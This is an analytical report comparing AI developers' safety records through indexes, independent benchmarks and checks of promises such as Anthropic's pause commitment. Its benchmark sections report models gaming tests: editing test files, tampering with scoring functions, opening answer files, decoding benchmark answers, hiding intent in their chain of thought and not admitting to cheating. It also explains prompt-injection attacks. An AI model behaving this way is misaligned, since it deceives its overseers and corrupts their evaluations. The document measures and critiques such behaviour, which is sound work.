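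| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

Only four reviewers have graded in every edition: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. Before the July 2026 edition, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined. A stricter panel would lower every score. That may have happened to some extent, since seven of the eight developers in both editions lost points, but it would not explain why Meta gained.

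A new reviewer could have been unusually generous to Meta in particular, but the effect would need to be large. If seven people graded every domain, one replacement would have to grade Meta about 1.5 points higher than their predecessor in all six domains to raise its score by 0.22. With only four graders per domain, the replacement would still have to grade Meta about 0.9 points higher, nearly a full letter grade. The institute could settle the question by publishing how scores changed among the reviewers who stayed, without naming anyone.

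In July 2026 the institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use. Both belong to the current harms domain, the only one where Meta's grade fell, so they can't have caused the rise in Meta's overall grade and may have made it smaller. They also can't explain much of xAI's fall, because its current harms grade was an F before and after.

Changes to the indicators affect comparisons more over longer periods. Between December 2024 and July 2025 the Future of Life Institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, and five of the six developers in both editions gained between 0.21 and 0.78 points. Meta's gain of 0.41 was in the middle of that range, so it is weak evidence of a change at Meta in particular. Trends within a single domain are also unreliable. The institute counted lobbying under governance in July 2025 but had moved it to information sharing by December.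 In July 2025 it also took its assessment of safety frameworks directly from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, but by July 2026 its own reviewers scored the frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators as a guide.

The survey is the most serious rival explanation, because Meta answered it for the July 2026 edition and xAI did not. In December 2025, xAI had answered and Meta had not. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators of information sharing. In the first edition, developers that chose not to engage received a fixed penalty of one grade step in that domain. That penalty was worth about 0.05 to 0.07 points overall, roughly the gap between xAI and Meta in December 2025.

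The published letter grades limit how much this could matter. Meta rose from a D- to a D+ in information sharing, a gain of between 0.3 and 1.0 points in that domain and between 0.05 and 0.17 points overall. That is between a quarter and three-quarters of its total rise. Without that gain, Meta would have scored at least 1.15 and still come fourth, but its improvement since December could have been as small as 0.05.

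xAI went from a C to a D in the same domain, which cost it between 0.12 and 0.22 points overall. Had it avoided the whole of that loss, it would have scored at most about 0.87, level with Alibaba and just behind Z.ai. But the survey probably matters beyond information sharing. Sixteen of its questions are about whistleblowing, which dominates the governance domain, and there xAI fell from a D to an F. Others ask about outside testing and the use of models inside the company. Some of xAI's decline may therefore be a decline in what it told the institute. (What the two companies actually did in these months is the subject of a later section.)

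Answering a survey shows some willingness to face questions. But it takes a company very little effort, and it should not count as a change in how the company tests or restricts its models.

The scores of Z.ai and DeepSeek, which publish little, have fluctuated the most. It is unlikely that either company's practice improved and then collapsed within a year. Reviewers disagree about what an empty record means. In July 2026, some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. When a developer publishes this little, a half-point change between editions may reflect only how the panel interprets missing information.

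**The reviewers' outlook.** Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Their outlook could lower every developer's grades, and it should matter most in existential safety, where no developer scored above a D+ in July. A reader who thinks these risks are exaggerated can leave that domain out and still get much the same result for Meta. The published grades imply that, across the other five domains, Meta would average 1.44 to 1.58 and Anthropic 2.85 to 2.93. The gap would be 1.27 to 1.49, compared with 1.34 when existential safety is included.

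After these checks, Meta shows a modest improvement, partly because it disclosed more, while xAI shows a larger decline that may partly reflect disclosing too little. Meta's score has at least risen in every edition since the first, which is better evidence of improvement than a single increase.

### What other measures show

Other organisations have graded the same developers, though none of them measures quite the same thing.

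Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest history, with editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on.) Its researchers check 100 indicators of how openly a developer describes its main model, including the training data, the computing power used and the effects on users. A developer gets a point for each indicator it satisfies.

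SaferAI rates how well developers manage risk, judging mostly by the safety frameworks they publish. It gave scores out of five in October 2024 and percentages in July 2025.

| Measure | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall score out of 4.3 | 0.65 (December 2024), 1.32 (July 2026) | 0.75 (December 2024), 0.65 (July 2026) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, out of 100 | 54 (2023), 60 (2024), 31 (2025) | 14 (2025) |
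| SaferAI's ratings | 0.7 out of 5 (October 2024), 22% (July 2025) | 0 out of 5 (October 2024), 18% (July 2025) |

Meta came first of ten developers in the 2023 Stanford index, with 54 points for Llama 2. By December 2025 it had fallen to 31 points, although its score in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had risen over the previous year. The two trends could both be right, because the indexes reward different things. Meta had published Llama 2's weights and a long technical paper, which earned it points in the Stanford index for openness about how it built the model. The AI Safety Index gives more credit for testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing a safety framework, where Meta started from almost nothing. The institute's first panel also criticised Meta for releasing model weights at all.

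Some of Meta's fall also comes from a change in the Stanford index. The researchers revised their indicators for the 2025 edition, and the average score dropped from 58 to 40. But Meta lost 29 points, well over the 18-point drop in the average, so a harder test does not seem to explain all of its fall.

The two indexes also disagreed about xAI. In December 2025 the institute's panel ranked xAI just above Meta and gave it a C for information sharing, against Meta's D-. The same month, the Stanford researchers gave xAI 14 points, the joint lowest score in their index, and Meta 31. The survey may partly explain the difference, since xAI had answered the institute's questions and Meta had not. The institute's information-sharing domain also covers policy positions and whether a company's leaders talk publicly about extreme risks, neither of which involves disclosing what data went into a model.

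SaferAI and the institute ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently in July 2025. SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the institute's panel put Google DeepMind far ahead overall, at 1.76 against 1.06. For safety frameworks alone, the panel gave both companies a D+. Meta's written framework was about as good as Google DeepMind's, but Meta had done much less of the testing and research that a framework is supposed to govern. A developer can probably catch up on documents before it catches up on practice, so a rating based on documents will tend to show an improvement early and may overstate it.

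AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed what developers were doing to avert catastrophic risks. In mid-2025 it ranked Anthropic first, with Meta and xAI far behind. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. It is still a useful record of one careful observer's view of the field at that time, but it can't show whether any developer has improved since.

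Agreement among these measures is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute uses indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, has drawn on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and in 2024 included Stanford's transparency scores among its own indicators. An error in any of these sources can therefore also appear in the AI Safety Index. Outsiders would do better to treat the measures as partly overlapping assessments of the same public documents, and to look for confirmation in other kinds of evidence, such as tests of the models themselves.

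### Improving the score instead of the practice

Organisations that care about a ranking learn how it works. The best-known study of this is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which describes how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. Some schools moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes, because the magazine did not count part-time students' scores. Others gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate. Both tactics improved the schools' figures without improving their teaching. A subtler effect was that schools shifted money and attention towards what the magazine measured and away from what it ignored.

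AI developers have similar opportunities. The Future of Life Institute lists ways each company can raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and many of the items call for documents. In July 2025 it advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies. Its December advice to Meta included completing the survey, which Meta did for the next edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies.

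*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's own press release, called the five survey responses that winter "a win for transparency". The responses did tell outsiders things they had not known, but they were still only the companies' descriptions of themselves. They are easy to overrate because both the institute and the companies gain when companies answer.

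So far there is little sign that developers are working hard to game the index. By July 2026 Anthropic had published its whistleblowing policy, but the other three companies that received the same advice in 2025 had not. Z.ai still had no safety framework, a year after the institute reminded it that it had promised one in Seoul. xAI had answered every earlier survey and then stopped. Companies trying to raise their grades probably would not have passed up such easy points. Law schools had far more at stake in their rankings, because applicants used them to choose where to study. It is not clear that any AI developer loses customers because of a D.

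That could change if governments or large customers start to use the grades. The index is partly protected against gaming because reviewers set their own weights, so a company cannot calculate how much a new document will raise its grade. Frequent changes to the indicators also make gaming harder. But both features make the scores harder to compare from year to year. An index with fixed weights and indicators would be easier to compare across years but also easier to game.

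Someone tracking a developer can guard against gaming by separating gains in documents from gains in conduct. Documents include new policies, survey answers and signatures on codes, while conduct includes capability tests on named models and release delays prompted by test results. In the July edition, the panel credited Meta with gains in both documents (a more detailed framework and a survey response) and conduct (more internal and external testing of its models).

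### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in its first appearance in the index, rejects the comparison. It told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to a report carried by NDTV. In a statement to Axios, it said that because its models are open-weight, the businesses that use them decide how to adapt and deploy them, and can build in whatever safety controls their situation requires. Mistral added that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models are a check on that power because outsiders can examine them.

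Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company had never responded to the survey. That explains some of the missing evidence but does not answer the objection.

The objection is partly sound. One indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very difficult for anyone who gives the weights away. Others, such as the disclosure of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model in its own products), fit companies that run their models as a service. The index also has no indicator for the concentration of power that Mistral worries about, or for the benefit of letting outsiders inspect a model.

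But openness explains little of Mistral's low score. A company that publishes weights can also publish a safety framework, test its models for dangerous capabilities before release and protect employees who report problems. Testing before release matters more for an open model, since its developer can't withdraw it afterwards. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which also release open models, a C- each for current harms, but gave Mistral an F after it performed poorly on safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks test models as released, before customers add any controls.

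If customers are responsible for the safeguards, as Mistral argues, they need to know what a model can do and where it fails, and only Mistral can tell them before release. A fairer index might excuse open-weight developers from the indicators that assume control over deployment and ask more of them on testing and documentation. Judging by the July report, that would probably not raise Mistral's grade much.

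## What independent tests of the models show

Published grades depend largely on what developers write about themselves. Outsiders can avoid this problem by testing the models, if they choose the tests. The developers' own results are too different to compare. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described how four companies test for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use and had tested its browser agent in 129 environments. OpenAI had published results for one kind of use, based on known attacks. Meta had tested its Llama models on a set of 97 tasks, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

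### How Gray Swan tests models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, runs the same tests on models from many developers. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each on one model. Gray Swan says its researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result. They keep the test items private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them. Coverage is uneven, with results for 54 models on the chemical and biological tests but only 20 on reward hacking.

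Gray Swan measures reward hacking by giving an agent (a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools) an ordinary task and recording whether it cheats. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some models have scored below 4%, which would be the lowest possible rate above zero if each scenario were run once, so Gray Swan must run at least some scenarios more than once.

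Two similar benchmarks show how AI agents can cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents chances to skip a checking step, infer an answer from information left near the task, or tamper with the function that scored them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming problems in which an agent could write the expected answers into its program or edit the file that tests it. The researchers looked for cheating with tests hidden from the agent, a second AI model as judge, and an automatic check for edited test files. The AI judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Borderline cases are harder to judge, so two benchmarks can report different rates for the same behaviour.

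The prompt-injection rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks on an agent succeeds. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one of these competitions, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once.

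Gray Swan also tests whether people can persuade a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, in a single message or over a longer conversation. The weapons figures look better than the injection figures partly because they measure the chance of success in one attempt instead of 15. Attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A determined attacker would try more than once, and iAfrica reported that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

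### Google came both first and last

The reward-hacking rates differ enormously between developers, and within Google they differ almost as much.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
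| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in a ranking of how rarely models bypass evaluation systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarised a TechCrunch report. The top four were all OpenAI models, so the company's result doesn't depend on a single model. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse.

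Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%) ranked first and second on prompt injection, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Google's lead is recent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that an earlier Gray Swan test, in late 2025, found attack success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted figures from July 2026 in which the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, so any Gemini model in that comparison must have done worse. Google had been working on the problem for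 some time. Google DeepMind (2025) described training Gemini on many automatically generated injection attacks so that it would learn to ignore them.

The change may be partly due to the tests. Claude Opus 5's 2.0% in July would beat Argon's 2.3% if both scores came from the same benchmark, but Gray Swan has since moved to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark. However, a change of test can hardly explain how Google went from well behind Anthropic to slightly ahead of it when both companies' models took the new version.

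The reward-hacking rates also changed quickly. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash at the start of September, and the tracker's report on Gemini 4 Neon is dated 18 November, eleven weeks later. Flash is one of Google's smaller, cheaper models and Neon belongs to a new generation, so the drop from 62.8% for Flash to 8.0% for Neon doesn't measure eleven weeks of progress. Size seems to matter at other companies too. In the July injection figures, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6 were easier to attack than the most capable one.

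A comparison between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is partly a comparison between a small model and a large one. A fairer comparison would match models by size and price. The difference in size and price doesn't excuse Google, though, because many customers choose the cheap model and Google offers it to them for work as an agent.

The 3.8 release also shows why outsiders should look at a whole set of results. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* (2026), Google claimed a "significant leap" in resistance to prompt injection for the Gemini 3.8 models and cited Gray Swan's measurements. The claim may well be correct, but readers could not have learned from the announcement that a model from the same family would come last on reward hacking when the tracker opened three months later. The release was also Google's third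 for Flash in six weeks, and at that pace a score can be out of date before anyone publishes it.

### How precise a rate from 25 scenarios is

A rate of 50.9% looks precise, but it rests on only 25 scenarios. Suppose a model's chance of cheating varies between scenarios, with a mean of *p* and a variance of σ². If a tester picks *k* scenarios at random and runs each one *m* times, the variance of the measured rate is:

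σ²/*k* + (*p*(1 − *p*) − σ²)/(*k* × *m*)

Extra runs reduce only the second term, because they give a better estimate of how often the model cheats in these scenarios but no information about scenarios the tester left out.

For example, a model might cheat half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between scenarios. If a tester ran each of the 25 scenarios 100 times and treated the results as 2,500 independent trials, the standard error would appear to be 1 point. The true standard error would be about 6 points, even after a million runs of the same scenarios.

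The spread between scenarios is greatest when a model always cheats in some scenarios and never in the others, which makes σ² equal to *p*(1 − *p*). The standard error is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/25), or about 10 points for both Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 points for Claude Opus 5.5. On this cautious assumption, the 12-point gap between Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash is smaller than its standard error of 14 points, so the order of the bottom two could easily be chance. Both models faced the same scenarios, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this. The 47-point gap between Grok and Opus is more than four standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

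At the top of the table, one scenario can determine the ranking. A model would get GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate if it cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. It would get about Opus 5.5's 4.1% if it always cheated in one scenario and almost never in the others. If Gray Swan added a 26th scenario in which Astra always cheated, Astra's rate would rise to 4.6%. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it could still reliably cheat in up to about 11% of all such situations, at the 95% confidence level.

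Injection results confirm that repeated attempts are not independent. In the late-2025 test, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Apparently, some targets are easy to break and others resist repeated attacks.

All this assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter, which they aren't, because researchers wrote them. Anthropic gave a related warning about its own search for bad behaviour in models. Its researchers had adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so a lower rate of bad behaviour in another model might only mean that they hadn't found the scenario that would make it misbehave.

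### A second test of cheating

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, has its own test, CheatBench. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, the researchers wrote difficult tasks in ten categories, from mathematics to professional analysis, and planted a file with the answer in each. They did not tell the models to leave the file alone.

Of the models named in that account, OpenAI's Astra had the lowest cheating rate in September 2026, at 48.2%, and Grok 4.6 had the highest, at 81.5%. Rates also varied widely by type of task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks but in every task that involved writing a complex report or answering knowledge questions. In one protein-design task, a Claude Opus model failed seven times, found another agent's finished calculations, wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and then opened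 the file.

CAIS had newer figures in October, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek were both at 75%, and Grok was at 78%. CAIS had also tested Muse Spark 1.3 in September, when the lowest rate was reportedly Astra's 48.2%. If both accounts are right, the Meta model's rate fell by at least nine points within weeks, so CAIS presumably changed something about the test.

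| Developer | Gray Swan, reward hacking | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 48.2% (Astra, September) |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) | 11% (Opus 5.5, October) |
| Google DeepMind | 8.0% to 62.8% | 75% (Gemini, October) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6, September) |

Largely the same developers do badly on both tests. xAI is near the bottom of both, which makes its poor result much harder to blame on one set of scenarios. The scores themselves differ, most of all for OpenAI. Part of the reason may be that CAIS tested an earlier version of Astra. CheatBench also uses harder tasks and leaves the answer within reach, while Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary. Mantas Mazeika, a CAIS researcher, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A cheating rate therefore means little without a description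 of the tasks and instructions.

### Has OpenAI reduced reward hacking?

OpenAI's models used to be notorious for reward hacking. In 2025, METR tested o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, on research-engineering tasks. Buntz (2026) recounts in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that METR found reward hacking in up to 100% of runs on certain tasks where o3 could see the scoring function. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same period, used similar tricks.

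In 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit to it when asked. CyberScoop listed the models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. In these tests, the models had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into simulated computer systems. GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

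o3's 100%, GPT-5.4's 14.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% should not be read as a steady improvement, because the figures come from three different tests and the 100% applies only to tasks where METR found the most cheating. CheatBench's figure for Astra in September was much higher, at 48.2%. The figures for Anthropic's models also vary widely. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI.

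Still, OpenAI has probably made some real improvement. Its models hold the first four places in a test that was difficult for other developers' models, and the company says it has required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training since July. But nobody can say how large the improvement is until someone runs the older and newer models on the same scenarios.

### Refusals, and safeguards outside the model

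A model can also do harm by helping a user it should refuse. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which launched on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker, measures how well models refuse harmful requests. Artificial Analysis is best known for comparing models' capabilities and prices. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with a new one that uses common tricks for getting around refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias.

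A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that measured only refusals. The index therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. Its score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. Unlike in Gray Swan's weapons tests, a developer can't improve its score much by making its models refuse anything that mentions chemistry.

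Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters, reasoning that a motivated attacker would face the same setup. This is sensible, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But it means the index compares complete products from some developers with bare models from others. An open-weight developer that scores poorly may have trained its model as carefully as a closed rival and scored lower only because the rival had filters.

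Filters can make a large difference. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards outside the model took effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly describes using secure test environments, monitoring and other controls to make up for weaknesses in the model itself. Customers care about the result with filters on because they use the finished product, but outsiders need the result without filters to judge how well a developer trains its models. They need both results to see what happens if the filters fail.

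### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a bigger threat to these results, because it could make good scores meaningless. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem in its newer models, and Anthropic cites work on it by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. MIRI's report describes an especially clear case from March 2026, when Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

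A model that recognises some tests and behaves well in them could cheat much more often in other runs than its measured rate suggests. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *a* of its runs and never cheats in those, but cheats at a rate *c* in the rest. The measured rate is then (1 − *a*) × *c*. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the test 90% of the time, its measured 0.8% would correspond to a rate of 8% in the runs where it did not. At 50% recognition, the figure would be 1.6%. These figures are illustrations, and there is no public evidence that Astra's low score came about this way. But more capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so the lowest measured rates need the most checking.

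Testers normally look in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs that it recognises a test. Training can make this evidence unreliable. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that when researchers penalised a model for thinking about cheating, most of the cheating continued and the model hid its intent. UK AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. A developer that wants outsiders to believe a low reported rate of test recognition should therefore also disclose whether it trained on the chain of thought.

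### Gray Swan's ties to the developers

Gray Swan has a policy of funding its public evaluations itself and controlling the findings, which protects the tracker from direct interference by a sponsor. The company still has an interest in good relations with developers, because they are also its customers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises testing services to them, including findings they can cite in their own system cards.

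Developers have also helped with the tests. The paper on the injection competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American governments. Nvidia helped develop most of the tracker's benchmarks, and the 2 December list of changes mentions a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark. Companies that help design a test may learn what scores well on it. But Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, and Google, which has no authors on the competition paper, came first.

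The most awkward tie is to OpenAI. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2025 he also chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, he was to sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and observe the for-profit board's meetings. A year later, OpenAI's account of its procedures still described an oversight role for the committee, but it is not clear whether Kolter remains its chair. Because OpenAI's models came first, Gray Swan and OpenAI ought to state next to the results whether he does.

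There is no sign that Kolter's position affected the scores, and the gap between OpenAI and xAI is far too large for a minor scoring choice to explain. His position matters more for close comparisons, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, where one scenario could change the order. CheatBench is a useful check because CAIS runs it separately. The Artificial Analysis index is less independent because its launch partners include Gray Swan and Nvidia.

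### What a model's score says about its developer

Developers have a lot of control over reward hacking. According to NIST, the American government's standards agency, it can arise when a developer trains a model on tasks that the model can solve in unintended ways, so developers have to design those tasks carefully. A low rate of reward hacking is therefore some evidence of careful training. The evidence is stronger when the rate is low across several models, as it is for OpenAI, or across separate tests, as it is for Claude Opus 5.5.

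But outsiders can learn little from a score about the rest of a developer's practice. Gray Swan tests released models, while some of the most serious risks arise during training and internal use. OpenAI's models score best on reward hacking, and the Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment in July, partly because it runs a broad set of tests. Yet in November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations and the scores could both be right, because a company can train its public models well and still contain its experimental ones poorly.

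The tests also don't cover models that a developer decides not to release. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. That decision could be among the best evidence of care in OpenAI's record.

A bad score is usually more informative than a good one. A model can score well because of filters, because the test covered a narrow set of scenarios, or because the model detected that it was being tested. If a closed model cheats in half of its runs or more, either the developer did not test for this behaviour properly, or it found the problem and released the model anyway, or its own tests were very different from Gray Swan's. Google and xAI could show which of these explanations applies to them by publishing the reward-hacking tests they ran before releasing Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7.

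## Checking promises against later conduct

Outsiders learn little from tests of released models about how a developer decides whether to train or release the next one, and many of a developer's promises concern those decisions. Promises are the easiest part of a safety record to fake, but they become useful evidence once outsiders can compare them with the developer's later conduct. The comparison takes patience because developers keep rewriting their promises. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026.

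### How to score a promise

The first step is to copy the exact wording of the promise, with its date and source. Small differences in wording can decide whether a developer has promised anything. In 2023, leading AI companies made a set of voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first group of companies made commitments about models more powerful than any then available. The companies that signed two months later made commitments about any model more powerful than their own best. Read literally, the first group's wording required nothing of a company that never overtook the industry's best models.

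The verb also matters, because "we will" is a promise, while "we aim to" and "we strive to" are statements of intent that a developer can hardly break. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduces a public list of safety goals and openly describes them as "not hard commitments".

The next step is to save every version of the document, ideally in a public web archive that the developer does not control. Wang and colleagues found that companies often withdraw documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. Anthropic makes the job easier by keeping old versions online. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) also has marked-up comparisons for four of the versions up to May 2026, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which contain some of the most important changes. Outsiders have to compare those themselves, clause by clause, and should include the footnotes and definitions.

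Before looking at what the developer did, a reviewer writes down what would count as keeping the promise: which action, by what date or under what condition, and on what evidence. Without this step, reviewers tend to let their existing opinion of the developer decide whether it kept its word. The reviewer then gives the promise one of five scores.

| Score | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what it promised, on time, and the evidence meets the test set in advance |
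| Late | The developer did it after the deadline |
| Broken | The deadline passed and the developer has still not done it, or it acted against the promise |
| Changed before it fell due | The developer withdrew or weakened the promise before the deadline or condition arrived |
| Impossible to check | Outsiders cannot see the evidence, or the wording is too vague to test |

A promise that is not yet due stays open and gets no score. A broken promise can be changed to a late one if the company eventually keeps it. xAI, for instance, missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework but later published one. According to METR, twenty companies have made the Seoul promise to publish a framework, including four that joined later, but only twelve had published one by December 2025. The deadline was an international summit in Paris that February.

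Promises changed before they fell due, the fourth score, need a separate count. Suppose a developer makes ten promises, keeps four, delivers one late and withdraws the other five shortly before they fall due. It has kept 80% of the promises that fell due but only 40% of those it made. If it had also withdrawn the one it delivered late, the share of due promises kept would rise to 100%. A tracker who reports only that share rewards developers for withdrawing promises they expect to break.

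### Anthropic's pause commitment

Pause commitments are a hard test of this method, because a developer would have the most to lose when it had to honour them. Anthropic (2023) made the first one in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

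Each level required stronger protections than the one below. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its protections. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. According to a footnote, the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

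Anthropic featured the commitment prominently. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to a British government initiative, called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated those words in May 2025.

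Several smaller promises changed in the meantime. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. That lapse was potentially more serious than the delay, because such tests can miss a dangerous capability. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would probably not have discovered either lapse if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

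Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May 2025 it switched on ASL-3 protections for one new model, Claude Opus 4. It has not said when that model's training reached the point where the tests would have been due, so outsiders can't be sure that Anthropic dropped the promise before then.

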